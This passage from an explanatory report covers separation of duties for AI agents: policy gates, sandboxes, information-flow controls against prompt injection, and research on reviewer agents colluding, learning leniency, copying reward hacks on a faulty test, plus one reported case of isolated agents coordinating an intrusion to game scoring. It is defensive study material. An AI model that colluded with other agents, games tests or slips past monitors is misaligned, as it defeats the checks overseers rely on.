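A surprise audit brings in someone the colluding employees did not choose and cannot prepare for. They would have to recruit the auditor too, or hide the fraud well enough to pass an inspection at any time. ACFE compared organisations that had surprise audits and other controls at the time of the fraud with those that did not.

| Control | Organisations with it | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without |
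|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Hotline for reporting fraud | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | 14% | $100,000 / $108,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |

The lower losses in organisations with surprise audits and rotation may not be effects of those controls. A code of conduct, in the last row, went with the same 50% reduction in median loss as surprise audits, and it seems unlikely that a written code halves what people steal. Organisations that have one probably differ in many other ways. Larger organisations were also far more likely to use surprise audits and rotation. Among those with at least 100 employees, 52% carried out surprise audits and 32% used rotation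 or mandatory holidays, compared with 16% and 8% of smaller ones.

Even without such differences, the comparison could be misleading, because it includes only detected frauds. If surprise audits uncover many small thefts that would otherwise go unnoticed, they lower the median loss even if they prevent no large thefts. The comparison also combines frauds by one person with frauds by several, so it does not show which controls work against collusion.

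The evidence for reporting channels is stronger because examiners recorded how each fraud was first detected. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Among the frauds discovered, those by three or more people typically lasted as long as those by one person, even though each extra accomplice is another person who might reveal the fraud.

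Training people to recognise fraud might produce more tips, but the evidence is weaker than ACFE suggests. ACFE reports that trained employees were more than twice as likely as untrained ones to submit a tip that exposed a fraud. It bases this on the fact that 71% of the employees who submitted such tips had fraud training and 29% did not. But 67% of the organisations in the study trained their employees, so about 67% of these tips would be expected to come from trained employees even if training had no effect. Allowing for this, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely to submit one.

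Leib recommends forgiving people who took part in a fraud if they come forward. This would give each accomplice a way out and make them less sure that the others will stay silent. She also suggests punishing even small deceptions, to stop dishonesty from spreading. Both ideas follow from the finding that dishonesty is contagious, which does not show that either policy works.

Changing how people are paid has better experimental support. In Weisel and Shalvi's game, fixing player B's pay cut the total cost per round from €8.56 to €2.80, where honest play would have cost €1.16 under the original terms. A company could apply this by paying the person who approves a sale no commission on it. In the experiment, however, player A could not share the winnings with B. An employee who steals money can offer the approver part of it, which again gives both of them a reason to cheat.

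## Separation rules in AI agent systems

A company can divide a sensitive task among AI agents as it would among employees, but the division protects it only under three conditions:

- Somebody has listed the sensitive task and the actions it requires.
- The parties that share the task are really distinct.
- Every action has to pass a check that the agents cannot bypass.

Two agents with different names may be less separate than two employees, because they can run on the same model, work for the same operator and share a memory. Suppose the shop gives one agent its customer records and another its outgoing email. If both use the same memory, the first can store a customer's details there and the second can email them to a stranger, so splitting the job has gained the shop little. If both run on the same model, a planted message that misleads one may well mislead the other, in which case a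 second approval adds little.

Separate logins do not make agents distinct either. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions its holder may take, and that security teams must verify whom an agent is acting for.

### A check outside the model

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, independent researcher Qishuai Jing tested a simple safeguard, which was to tell a model to seek approval before any dangerous operation. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra and asked each to rule on 150 cases, five times per case. The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One treated a bare request to go ahead as approval, and all three often changed their answer when a case was repeated.

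The 78.1% overstates how often the models disobeyed, because Jing's headline figures count a request for confirmation as permission, even though a model that stops to ask has followed the instruction. The figures are counted this way on the assumption that an unsupervised agent would approve its own requests, so the 78.1% is a better guide to what happens when an agent can do that.

Jing's own design moves the check into separate software with four roles:

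- The planner drafts an action.
- The policy gate allows the action, refuses it or asks a person, and treats silence as a refusal.
- The executor runs the action only if it has a valid approval.
- The auditor reviews a log of decisions and actions.

The agent cannot write to the gate, its rules or the log. The planner can describe an action in a fixed form, with an operation from a short list and the full path of each file, so the gate does not have to work out what a complicated command would do.

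Each approval includes a hash, a short code computed from the exact bytes that will run. The gate and the executor both recompute the hash, and if anyone has changed the file, the hashes no longer match and the executor does not run it. Nash and Poland proposed a similar protection for invoices, in which a change of price would erase an officer's name. Each approval also works only once, so an agent cannot reuse it later.

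Jing added both features after earlier versions failed in testing. One version checked only the description of an action, and in two of seven trials a file swapped in after approval deleted a decoy. With the byte check, none of the seven replacement files ran.

The benchmark has 313 cases and compares eight versions of the system, and the table shows five of them. The attack success rates cover 117 disguised forms of forbidden commands, and the benign denial rates cover 54 ordinary tasks.

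| Version | Attack success rate | Benign denial rate |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that reads the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without the byte check | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with the byte check | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The byte check made no difference to disguised commands, but it raised the block rate for attacks on the approvals themselves from 61.3% to 90.3%. The sandbox, which limits the files and other resources a program can reach, accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7%. It also accounts for every refusal of a benign task. Six of the 54 tasks failed, largely because the gate allows writing in places the sandbox does not.

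The 7.7% comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. When Jing reran some of the attacks on the real sandbox, five of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The sandbox's true failure rate is less certain than these similar figures suggest, because the model had predicted only 3.0% for those 66 attacks and had not predicted any of the five that took effect. The sandbox still clearly helps, since 45 of 88 commands ran only when Jing turned it off.

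The cases all test single actions and their approvals, not composite harms. Jing left collusion between agents out of scope. The gate could validly approve the shop agent's request to read customer records and later its request to send an email.

To stop the leak, the gate would have to compare each request with the log of earlier actions, as dynamic separation of duty requires. Jing found that such a log lost 9.7% of its records when two programs wrote to it at the same time, and 31.3% when eight did. Locking the file eliminated the loss but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Without the lock, a history-based rule could let the email through because the record of the earlier read was missing.

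### Splitting the work of building a program

An agent that can both write a program and run it can do damage on its own. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for running groups of agents that divides these jobs. An agent may edit the file that tells a computer how to build a program, but only a person can approve that file. The approval covers the exact bytes the person read, so any later edit cancels it.

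Larger builds have three stages, each with different access:

| Stage | Network access | Private source code | Where it can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch public components | Yes | None | A store of downloaded components |
| Build the program | No | Read only | The finished program |
| Run the program | No | None; it receives the finished program | One new output folder |

One agent fetches and builds the code, and another runs the result. If a planted instruction misleads the builder, it may produce a harmful program but has no authority to run it. But building a program can execute some code, so the build stage still needs its own sandbox.

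Once a stage has seen private code, no later stage gets the network back. This breaks up a completion set much like the shop's.

Eisenach and colleagues apply the same idea to research. A private agent can read a company's project but has no network access, while a researcher agent can search the web but cannot see the project. The two communicate only by message. Everything the researcher knows about the project has to come from those messages, which limits what it can leak. If the private agent sends one message with a fixed length of k bytes, then:

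information about the project in everything the researcher sends ≤ information about the project in the message ≤ 8k bits

A 100-byte question can therefore leak at most 800 bits, however many web searches follow. That is tiny compared with a large program but enough for a password. Each further message raises the limit, and the number and timing of messages can also carry information. L3M does not yet cap the total.

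The split suits research because a useful question can be short and reveal little. It would help the shop less, because a reply to a customer about her order has to include details from her record.

L3M does not require a company to divide the work this way. It lets a person give one agent both the private code and access to any website. L3M also has a reviewer check risky actions, but the reviewer runs on the agent's own model unless someone has set up a smaller one. When they share a model, the agent and the reviewer have separate roles and tools but may make the same mistakes.

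Computer-checked proofs support some of L3M's guarantees, for example that a new agent never receives more authority than the agent that created it. The proofs cover individual checks, not a whole session. Eisenach and colleagues measured how much work agents could do under the restrictions but did not test attacks. On 37 tasks with three attempts each, the same model solved 59.5% in Claude Code with no permission checks, 41.7% in L3M with general command access, and 27.0% when L3M limited it to actions that the system could undo or whose reach a person had limited in advance. The gap between Claude Code and L3M may partly reflect a lack of tuning in the new system, so the drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is a fairer measure of how much the restrictions reduced performance.

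### Limits on what one session may combine

A company that wants to keep a single agent can instead limit which capabilities the agent combines in one session. Meta's rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of these three: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and communicating outward or changing a system's state.

The shop's agent reads customer records and sends email outside the company, so it has access to private data and can communicate outward. It complies with the rule if it takes instructions only from the shop's staff and reads nothing outsiders wrote. But it could still misunderstand an instruction and email the records to a stranger. The rule therefore permits the pair of actions that makes up the shop's completion set.

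A real customer service agent also reads messages from customers, which anyone could have written, so it has all three properties. The shop could limit it to messages from trusted senders or remove its access to customer records, but either change would make it much less useful. The remaining option is to let the agent email trusted addresses freely and have an employee approve messages to any other address. This would catch the leak if the employee reads the message properly, but Meta warns that people may approve such requests blindly.

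Meta's rule would have required supervision for the salary email in *ChainCaps* only because the agent fetched industry figures from the web, which counts as untrusted input. If the agent had taken the figures from a trusted internal report, it could have sent the same salaries to the same people without supervision. Meta designed the rule to limit the damage from prompt injection and says it does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges.

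A rule can also ban the harmful combination directly. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a list of pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session, such as reading a confidential document and sending a message outside. A gate outside the model records the types of action already taken in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. The list can also contain ordered sequences of three or more actions, for harmful sequences in which every pair is acceptable.

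Muruaga proves that this works if every harmful outcome needs at least one pair on the list. The proof uses Brewer and Nash's argument for their read rule and requires the gate to handle one request at a time. Otherwise, two agents could request both actions in a pair at the same moment, and both requests would pass because neither was on the record yet.

The list of pairs has to be complete. In tests on 544 data theft cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, the test setup itself supplied the attacker's action, so every theft succeeded without a defence. None succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did when Muruaga removed a single pair.

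The gate also depends on correct labels for each action. On another benchmark, the list already included the pair that would have stopped 60 of 200 stealthy attacks, but they got through because the classifier had labelled two data-exporting tools "write" instead of "send outside".

Muruaga's whole system moderately reduced the completion of legitimate tasks. In tests of one current model on 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person granted approvals and by 13.9 points when nobody did. The ban on combinations accounts for only part of this loss, because the system also checks the agent's identity, its budget and whether each action fits the task.

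The ban is harder to apply to the shop, because its agent needs to read records and send email in the same session to answer questions about orders. Muruaga lets the person who starts a session lift the ban on a pair by declaring a task that requires both actions. The shop would probably have to do this for its agent to work, but doing so would remove the protection against the leak. The gate checks only the types of action, not whether the email goes to the right customer. Its record also covers only one session, so the gate cannot block a forbidden pair that is split across two.

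### Following data between tools and agents

A more precise approach is to track where information goes. SEAgent, a system described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does this with mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every agent and no agent can waive them.

SEAgent builds a graph of users, agents, tools and databases as the agents work. An arrow shows that information or a request has passed from one to another. Each tool has labels that describe what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the operation is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether they are personal. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against rules that describe forbidden paths.

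One of these rules forbids any path from a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data to the tool that sends email. If the shop labels its customer records as highly sensitive personal data, the graph contains a path from the records through the agent to the email, and SEAgent blocks the message. The path can pass through any number of agents, so the rule still works if one agent reads the records and passes them to another to send.

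The same rule would block a reply to a customer about her own order unless the shop wrote an exception. SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, so the agent could still post the records to a web form.

Ji and colleagues' SEAgent cut the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can take over an agent. It also cut data theft on InjecAgent from between 43% and 46% to zero. But stolen data in InjecAgent always leaves through an email tool, the channel that SEAgent's rule covers. This result shows that SEAgent enforces the rule, but it doesn't show that a company's own rules would cover every channel.

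SEAgent blocked none of the harmless tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more. Both false alarms involved information from Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled as untrustworthy. There is much less evidence on groups of agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the defence on a single example. They switched off the labels and rules when they tested how well groups completed ordinary tasks, so that test doesn't show how much legitimate teamwork the rules would block.

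CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that fixes the possible steps in advance. A second model processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text but has no tools. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks a policy before passing the value to a tool.

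The shop's policy could allow private data in an email only if the recipient has a right to read it. The agent could then send a customer her own order details but not a stranger's, whereas a ban on combining the two types of action would block both emails. The shop would need reliable information about who may read each record.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent separately with CaMeL does not protect the group. One agent may correctly treat text from a database as untrusted but then include it in a message to a second agent, which treats the message as an instruction from its user and plans its steps accordingly. In the paper's example, text planted in a database caused the last of three agents to email job applicants' details to an outsider. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, every hierarchy of two or more agents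 has this weakness if any tool returns untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output, so this untrusted text never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. The table shows attack success rates over 949 cases for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
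|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks on their own, so the table gives little evidence of how much protection CaMeL would add for them. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test. CaMeL's effect on task completion is clearer. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, it lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels between agents lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

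These experiments ran without any policies on where data may go. They measured whether untrusted text could change an agent's steps, so they provide no evidence about the policy that would stop the shop's leak, or about how much legitimate email it would block.

Such policies are also the only protection when an attacker alters the data used by steps fixed in advance. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated home where the owner asked an agent to let in a guest whose identity number was in a message. Planted text changed the number, and the agent carried out the planned steps correctly but admitted the wrong person.

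### Problems that remain

An agent chooses its own steps, which makes them harder to list in advance than the steps of a purchase. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a report from company records. The agent can analyse the records on the company's own computers or send them to an outside service, and the two plans need different permissions. A list of harmful combinations based on one plan may miss those in the other. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting the agent explore with limited access first, then looking for a plan that works within the permissions it already has.

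Limiting each agent may not limit what the agents do together. Suppose a user authorises the purchase of one item, and the main agent passes the job to two others, each of which is allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but together they buy two. The system can prevent this by having an agent reserve the purchase in a shared record before making it, as long as no other agent can reserve it in between.

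Failures make the shared record harder to maintain. If a shop's website stops responding after an agent places an order, the system cannot tell whether the order went through. Ordinary software can repeat the request with the same identifying number, so that the website can detect the duplicate. An agent may instead revise its plan and order from another shop, which has no record of the earlier attempt. The system can prevent a second order by keeping the purchase reserved until the outcome of the first is clear, but this may hold up useful work indefinitely.

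Restrictions can also disappear as they pass between systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The company's policy records this restriction, but the credential that reaches the mail service grants only a general permission to send mail. The service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver any document to anybody, even though each component has applied its own rule correctly.

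A tool can likewise change its behaviour while its name and inputs stay the same, for example by starting to forward data to an outside company. This change could add a member to a completion set without anyone editing a permission. Zhou and Zhang propose written descriptions of everything a tool may read, send or change, which the gate could compare with the policy. Someone would have to keep the descriptions up to date, and many outside services do not let customers inspect how they work.

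Normal test runs can miss all of these problems. An agent may hold a dangerous permission that it never uses during the test, and a test in which every service responds on time will not show what happens after an order fails. Zhou and Zhang recommend benchmarks that introduce delays, simultaneous requests and withdrawn permissions, and that record both the unauthorised actions the agents took and those that were still possible.

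## Collusion between AI agents that check each other

A company that cannot write a rule for every harmful combination may have one AI agent review another's work. In the shop, a second agent could read each outgoing email and reject any that sends customer records to a stranger. This protects the shop only if the reviewer catches what the first agent gets wrong, and it can fail to do so in four ways:

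- Deliberate coordination: the agents agree to pursue something the shop has not approved.
- Learned leniency: each agent finds that approving the other's work turns out better than rejecting it, and stops checking.
- Copying: one agent sees another break a rule and does the same.
- Shared errors: both agents make the same mistake.

Deliberate coordination and learned leniency are forms of collusion. An agent can copy another without any agreement between them, as long as it can see what the other did. Agents can make the same errors without any contact, so keeping them apart cannot prevent shared errors.

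### Errors that reviewers share

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, 1% of bad actions (10% of 10%) get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of what the first misses, 5% get past both. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, so a company that tests them separately will see no difference.

More generally, if each reviewer misses a share p of bad actions and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

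share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful composites, both miss 1% of them when their errors are uncorrelated and about 5% when the correlation is 0.44. At a correlation of 1, both miss 10%, so the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among AI judges, which are models that pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. In the illustration, a correlation of that size would let 6% of bad actions through. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, which would cause judges that chose correctly to be marked wrong together.

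Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, it was only 0.07. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, three times as often as the leading ones. Even so, these figures imply that a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in about 5% of cases, roughly the same as two leading models from different companies. A weak reviewer can therefore catch about as many of a strong model's mistakes as a strong reviewer from another company would, though it will also reject much more good work.

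Adding reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues calculate that a panel of ten judges built from small models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

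### How two agents learn to be lenient

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, studied two agents that verify each other's work over ten episodes. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, who reused the experiment, describe how each episode works:

1. Each agent solves a task of its own, which produces a log of every tool it used.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each.
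3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the complete log.
4. The agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was in fact correct.
5. Each agent writes a private note, which it keeps for later episodes.

A log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, but five messages can carry only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, and the rule allows only rejection. In the runs that Luo and colleagues analysed, the other agent was right 87% of the time. At that rate, accepting the work without checking it earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earns 1.3.

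Shi and colleagues found that collusion arose in 93.6% of runs across ten models. A run counts as collusive if both agents accepted without the log in at least one episode, so this figure does not measure how often they did so. On a subset of ten task sequences, both agents accepted in 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B and 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the ten models at the tasks, colluded in 82%.

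Of 100 agents that ran on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Other pairs agreed openly in their messages to accept each other's summaries, so the behaviour can begin with either private leniency or a deliberate agreement.

Most of the work that the agents approved was correct. But in their own runs of the Qwen model, Luo and colleagues found that 10.5% of verdicts accepted faulty work. An agent that followed the rule would never have accepted it.

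### What keeps the habit going

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether such collusion survives after its original cause is removed. The experiment used a shorter version of the game, in which two agents each check a small program for bugs and exchange only two rounds of messages. The messages were again too short to contain any log, so an agent could never accept without breaking the rule.

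Cahyono let each pair play until both agents had accepted unverified work in two episodes, then saved the pair's history. This produced 45 histories, 15 for each of three models. Cahyono then resumed every history several times, changing one thing each time, for 1,325 runs including controls. Because each comparison starts from the same histories, differences in how the collusion began cannot explain the results.

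The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work. In the last four rows, rewards had also stopped.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
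| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Both agents' memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received rewards never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion. Pairs that had received rewards kept colluding after the rewards stopped, even when a notice told them so. Collusion that began with an open agreement was just as persistent.

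The penalty took away 10 points for each unverified acceptance. Accepting could no longer earn more than zero, so rejecting was the better choice however often the other agent was right. Yet without an explanation the penalty had no significant effect over four episodes. An audit message that named the violation worked well on GPT-6 Luna but much less well on the other two models.

Cahyono also replaced one agent by wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. With rewards stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but its partner still did in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, with the models in the same order as in the table. This ended the collusion, which requires both agents to accept unverified work, but the partner still reviewed the new agent's work leniently.

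If rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to collude too. Within five episodes, collusion returned in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6 Luna, all 15 with DeepSeek and 13 of 15 with Gemini. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer and its partner were different models.

Finally, Cahyono removed the message limit so agents could send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. Reviewers that had been colluding now read the logs and rejected the faulty work at once, even though their memories were intact. Across the three models, they accepted it in 2 of 135 cases.

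This fast recovery makes sense because the experiment had made it impossible to verify anything under the rule, so accepting a summary was a reasonable way to cope. The result does not show that agents that skip a check they could have done would be as easy to correct. Some agents do skip such checks. Luo and colleagues found that even when messages could carry the full log, untrained Qwen agents accepted the other agent's work without a complete copy of the log in 47.5% of verdicts. That figure may be too high, because their test counted a reformatted log as missing.

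Cahyono also kept only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily. The agents kept a full transcript as memory, so agents that store only summaries may behave differently.

### Cheats that spread by example

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if its code passed the faulty test.

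The agents in the table all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

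The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in a record that other agents could read, and about a third of those agents then cheated. A reviewer can therefore help a cheat spread even after rejecting it, if it leaves the rejected work visible. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would prevent this.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat was approved. After the same warning from a teammate, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

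Vaid also planted a cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Cheating carried over more within a single conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record.

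Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. About 80% of the agents in the study ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the headline figures mostly reflect that model's behavior. As in the verification game, an honest agent could not succeed, because correct code always failed. It is still unknown how often cheats spread when honest work can pass.

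### Deliberate coordination

Impossible tasks also played a part in a real case of agents working together against a check. Luo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test used a software repository as a message board. They then coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR found that the agents were trying to make the test's scoring system pass tasks that nobody could solve.

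*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents coordinate against their group when merely given the opportunity. The agents divide up shared work, such as software jobs or hospital resources. In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel but no suggestion to collude.

The researchers measured both what the agents wrote and what they did. An AI judge rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. To assess actions, the researchers calculated how far each agent's result fell short of the best it could have achieved given the others' choices. The pair with the private channel had a "coalition advantage" if its shortfall was smaller than that of the rest of the group.

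Across 19 models, the private channel raised the message rating by 0.51 points on average but had no detectable effect on the coalition advantage. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, about as many as chance would produce. In a larger follow-up with GPT-4.1 mini, the advantage rose significantly, but the researchers had picked that model because it scored high in the first experiment. A monitor that read only the messages would therefore often have flagged plans that the agents did not carry out.

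These agents shared work but did not review one another, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a reviewer would collude with another agent to approve something harmful. The researchers also tested a monitor that read the private channel and reported suspicious messages to the whole group. When pairs were told to maximise their own joint reward, the monitor cut the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4.

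### Flaws in tests of collusion detectors

Some detectors use a probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers that a model computes as it writes, rather than on its messages. Published tests suggest that probes can tell colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found three flaws in how researchers evaluate them.

In one of the two tasks, a committee votes between two options, and colluders try to get the worse one chosen. In the other, a review board decides whether to approve a change to a program. Each of the 36 code-review scenarios contains a flaw, such as a missing access check or a password written into the code, and colluders receive private instructions to get the change approved as it is. The code-review task produced 1,476 episodes, including 504 attempts at collusion, of which 316 succeeded.

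One flaw is scoring an episode after the vote, when the result reveals the collusion. On the committee task, a rule that only looked for votes for the colluders' option separated successful collusion from honest behaviour almost perfectly, but it detected nothing before the vote. The rule was less useful in code review, where honest boards also approve some flawed changes. With false alarms limited to 1% of episodes without collusion, it caught only 15% of collusion attempts there.

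Earlier tests also instructed every colluder to collude but gave no honest agent that instruction. A detector could therefore do well by recognising the instruction, even if it could not tell whether the agent followed it. To address this, Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction but refused to collude. A published type of probe could not tell these refusers from colluders, and the researchers' version of another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

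The remaining flaw affects comparisons between probes and monitors that read the public conversation. In more than half of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the bad option before the vote, so these monitors had almost nothing to find. A probe may beat them only because it has access to the hidden instruction.

The table compares the two tasks. A separation score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last two rows show results at a 1% false alarm rate.

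| Measure before the vote | Committee | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, separating colluders from refusers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Attempts with no public argument for the bad option | 57% | 52% |
| Attempts caught from agents' public positions | 5% | 36% |
| Attempts caught by a probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% | 49% |

For the last row, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let them choose whether to follow it. Because all the agents received it, a probe trained to distinguish those that followed it from those that refused could not rely on the instruction's presence. The probe still missed about half of the collusion attempts.

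Probes also didn't help with learned leniency. On the episodes released by Shi and colleagues, the researchers' probe did no better than chance, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their leniency openly. A company worried about this kind of collusion would do better to start by reading the agents' messages.

### Which remedies the evidence supports

Using different models helps somewhat with shared errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using different models. The scoring may also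 have favoured GPT-5.4, because it matched keywords in Korean and Claude wrote many of its reviews in English. The mixed pair still missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if the two reviewers' misses were independent.

Pairing different models does little to prevent leniency, since collusion usually returned in Cahyono's mixed pairs. The choice of model may matter more for copying, given how differently Claude Opus 5.5 behaved, but that result comes from one model on one type of task.

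The evidence is stronger for keeping agents' memories separate. Wiping both agents' memories always ended the collusion once rewards had stopped, while deleting only part of them usually failed. In Vaid's study, when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, seeing an accepted cheat made little difference to later cheating (39% compared with 32%). But the effect of a reset is temporary if the rewards continue. Under that condition, all 15 fresh pairs of DeepSeek agents were colluding again within five episodes. A reset also erases experience that may be useful for the work.

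Of the measures against leniency, giving the reviewer direct access to evidence has the best support. It ended established collusion at once in all three of Cahyono's models, without a reset or a penalty. When Nakamura and colleagues let agents see a reliable record of a coworker's availability, the share that believed a false claim about that availability fell from 8 in 40 to none. In the shop, the reviewer should therefore see the email itself and the customer's record, not the first agent's summary of them. This will not help if both agents misread the record in the same way.

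Penalties during the work have the weakest support. Luo and colleagues show that penalising only harmful mistakes is unreliable, because the more often the other agent is right, the harder it is to make checking worthwhile. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point and a wrong one loses one, with an extra penalty for accepting faulty work. If the other agent is right 87% of the time, the extra penalty must exceed about 11 points before rejecting unverified work pays off. At 95%, it must exceed 36.

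Their alternative is to train the model with rewards that depend on whether the evidence arrived. An agent loses a point for accepting work without the full log, even if the work is correct, and loses nothing for rejecting it. After 192 training runs, the share of episodes with collusion fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks. A trained agent also remained strict with an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent.

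This training requires software that can tell whether the full log has arrived. A company could also run that software outside the agents, like the policy gate in Jing's design, to block any approval made without the full log.

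## Monitors that judge many requests together

A company that runs all its own agents can decide what each may do and give a reviewer the complete log. The provider of a public AI model doesn't choose its customers' tasks and usually can't divide permissions among them. But it receives every request, so a stateful monitor can judge each new one together with earlier ones from the same conversation, the same user or the whole platform.

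### Rereading one conversation

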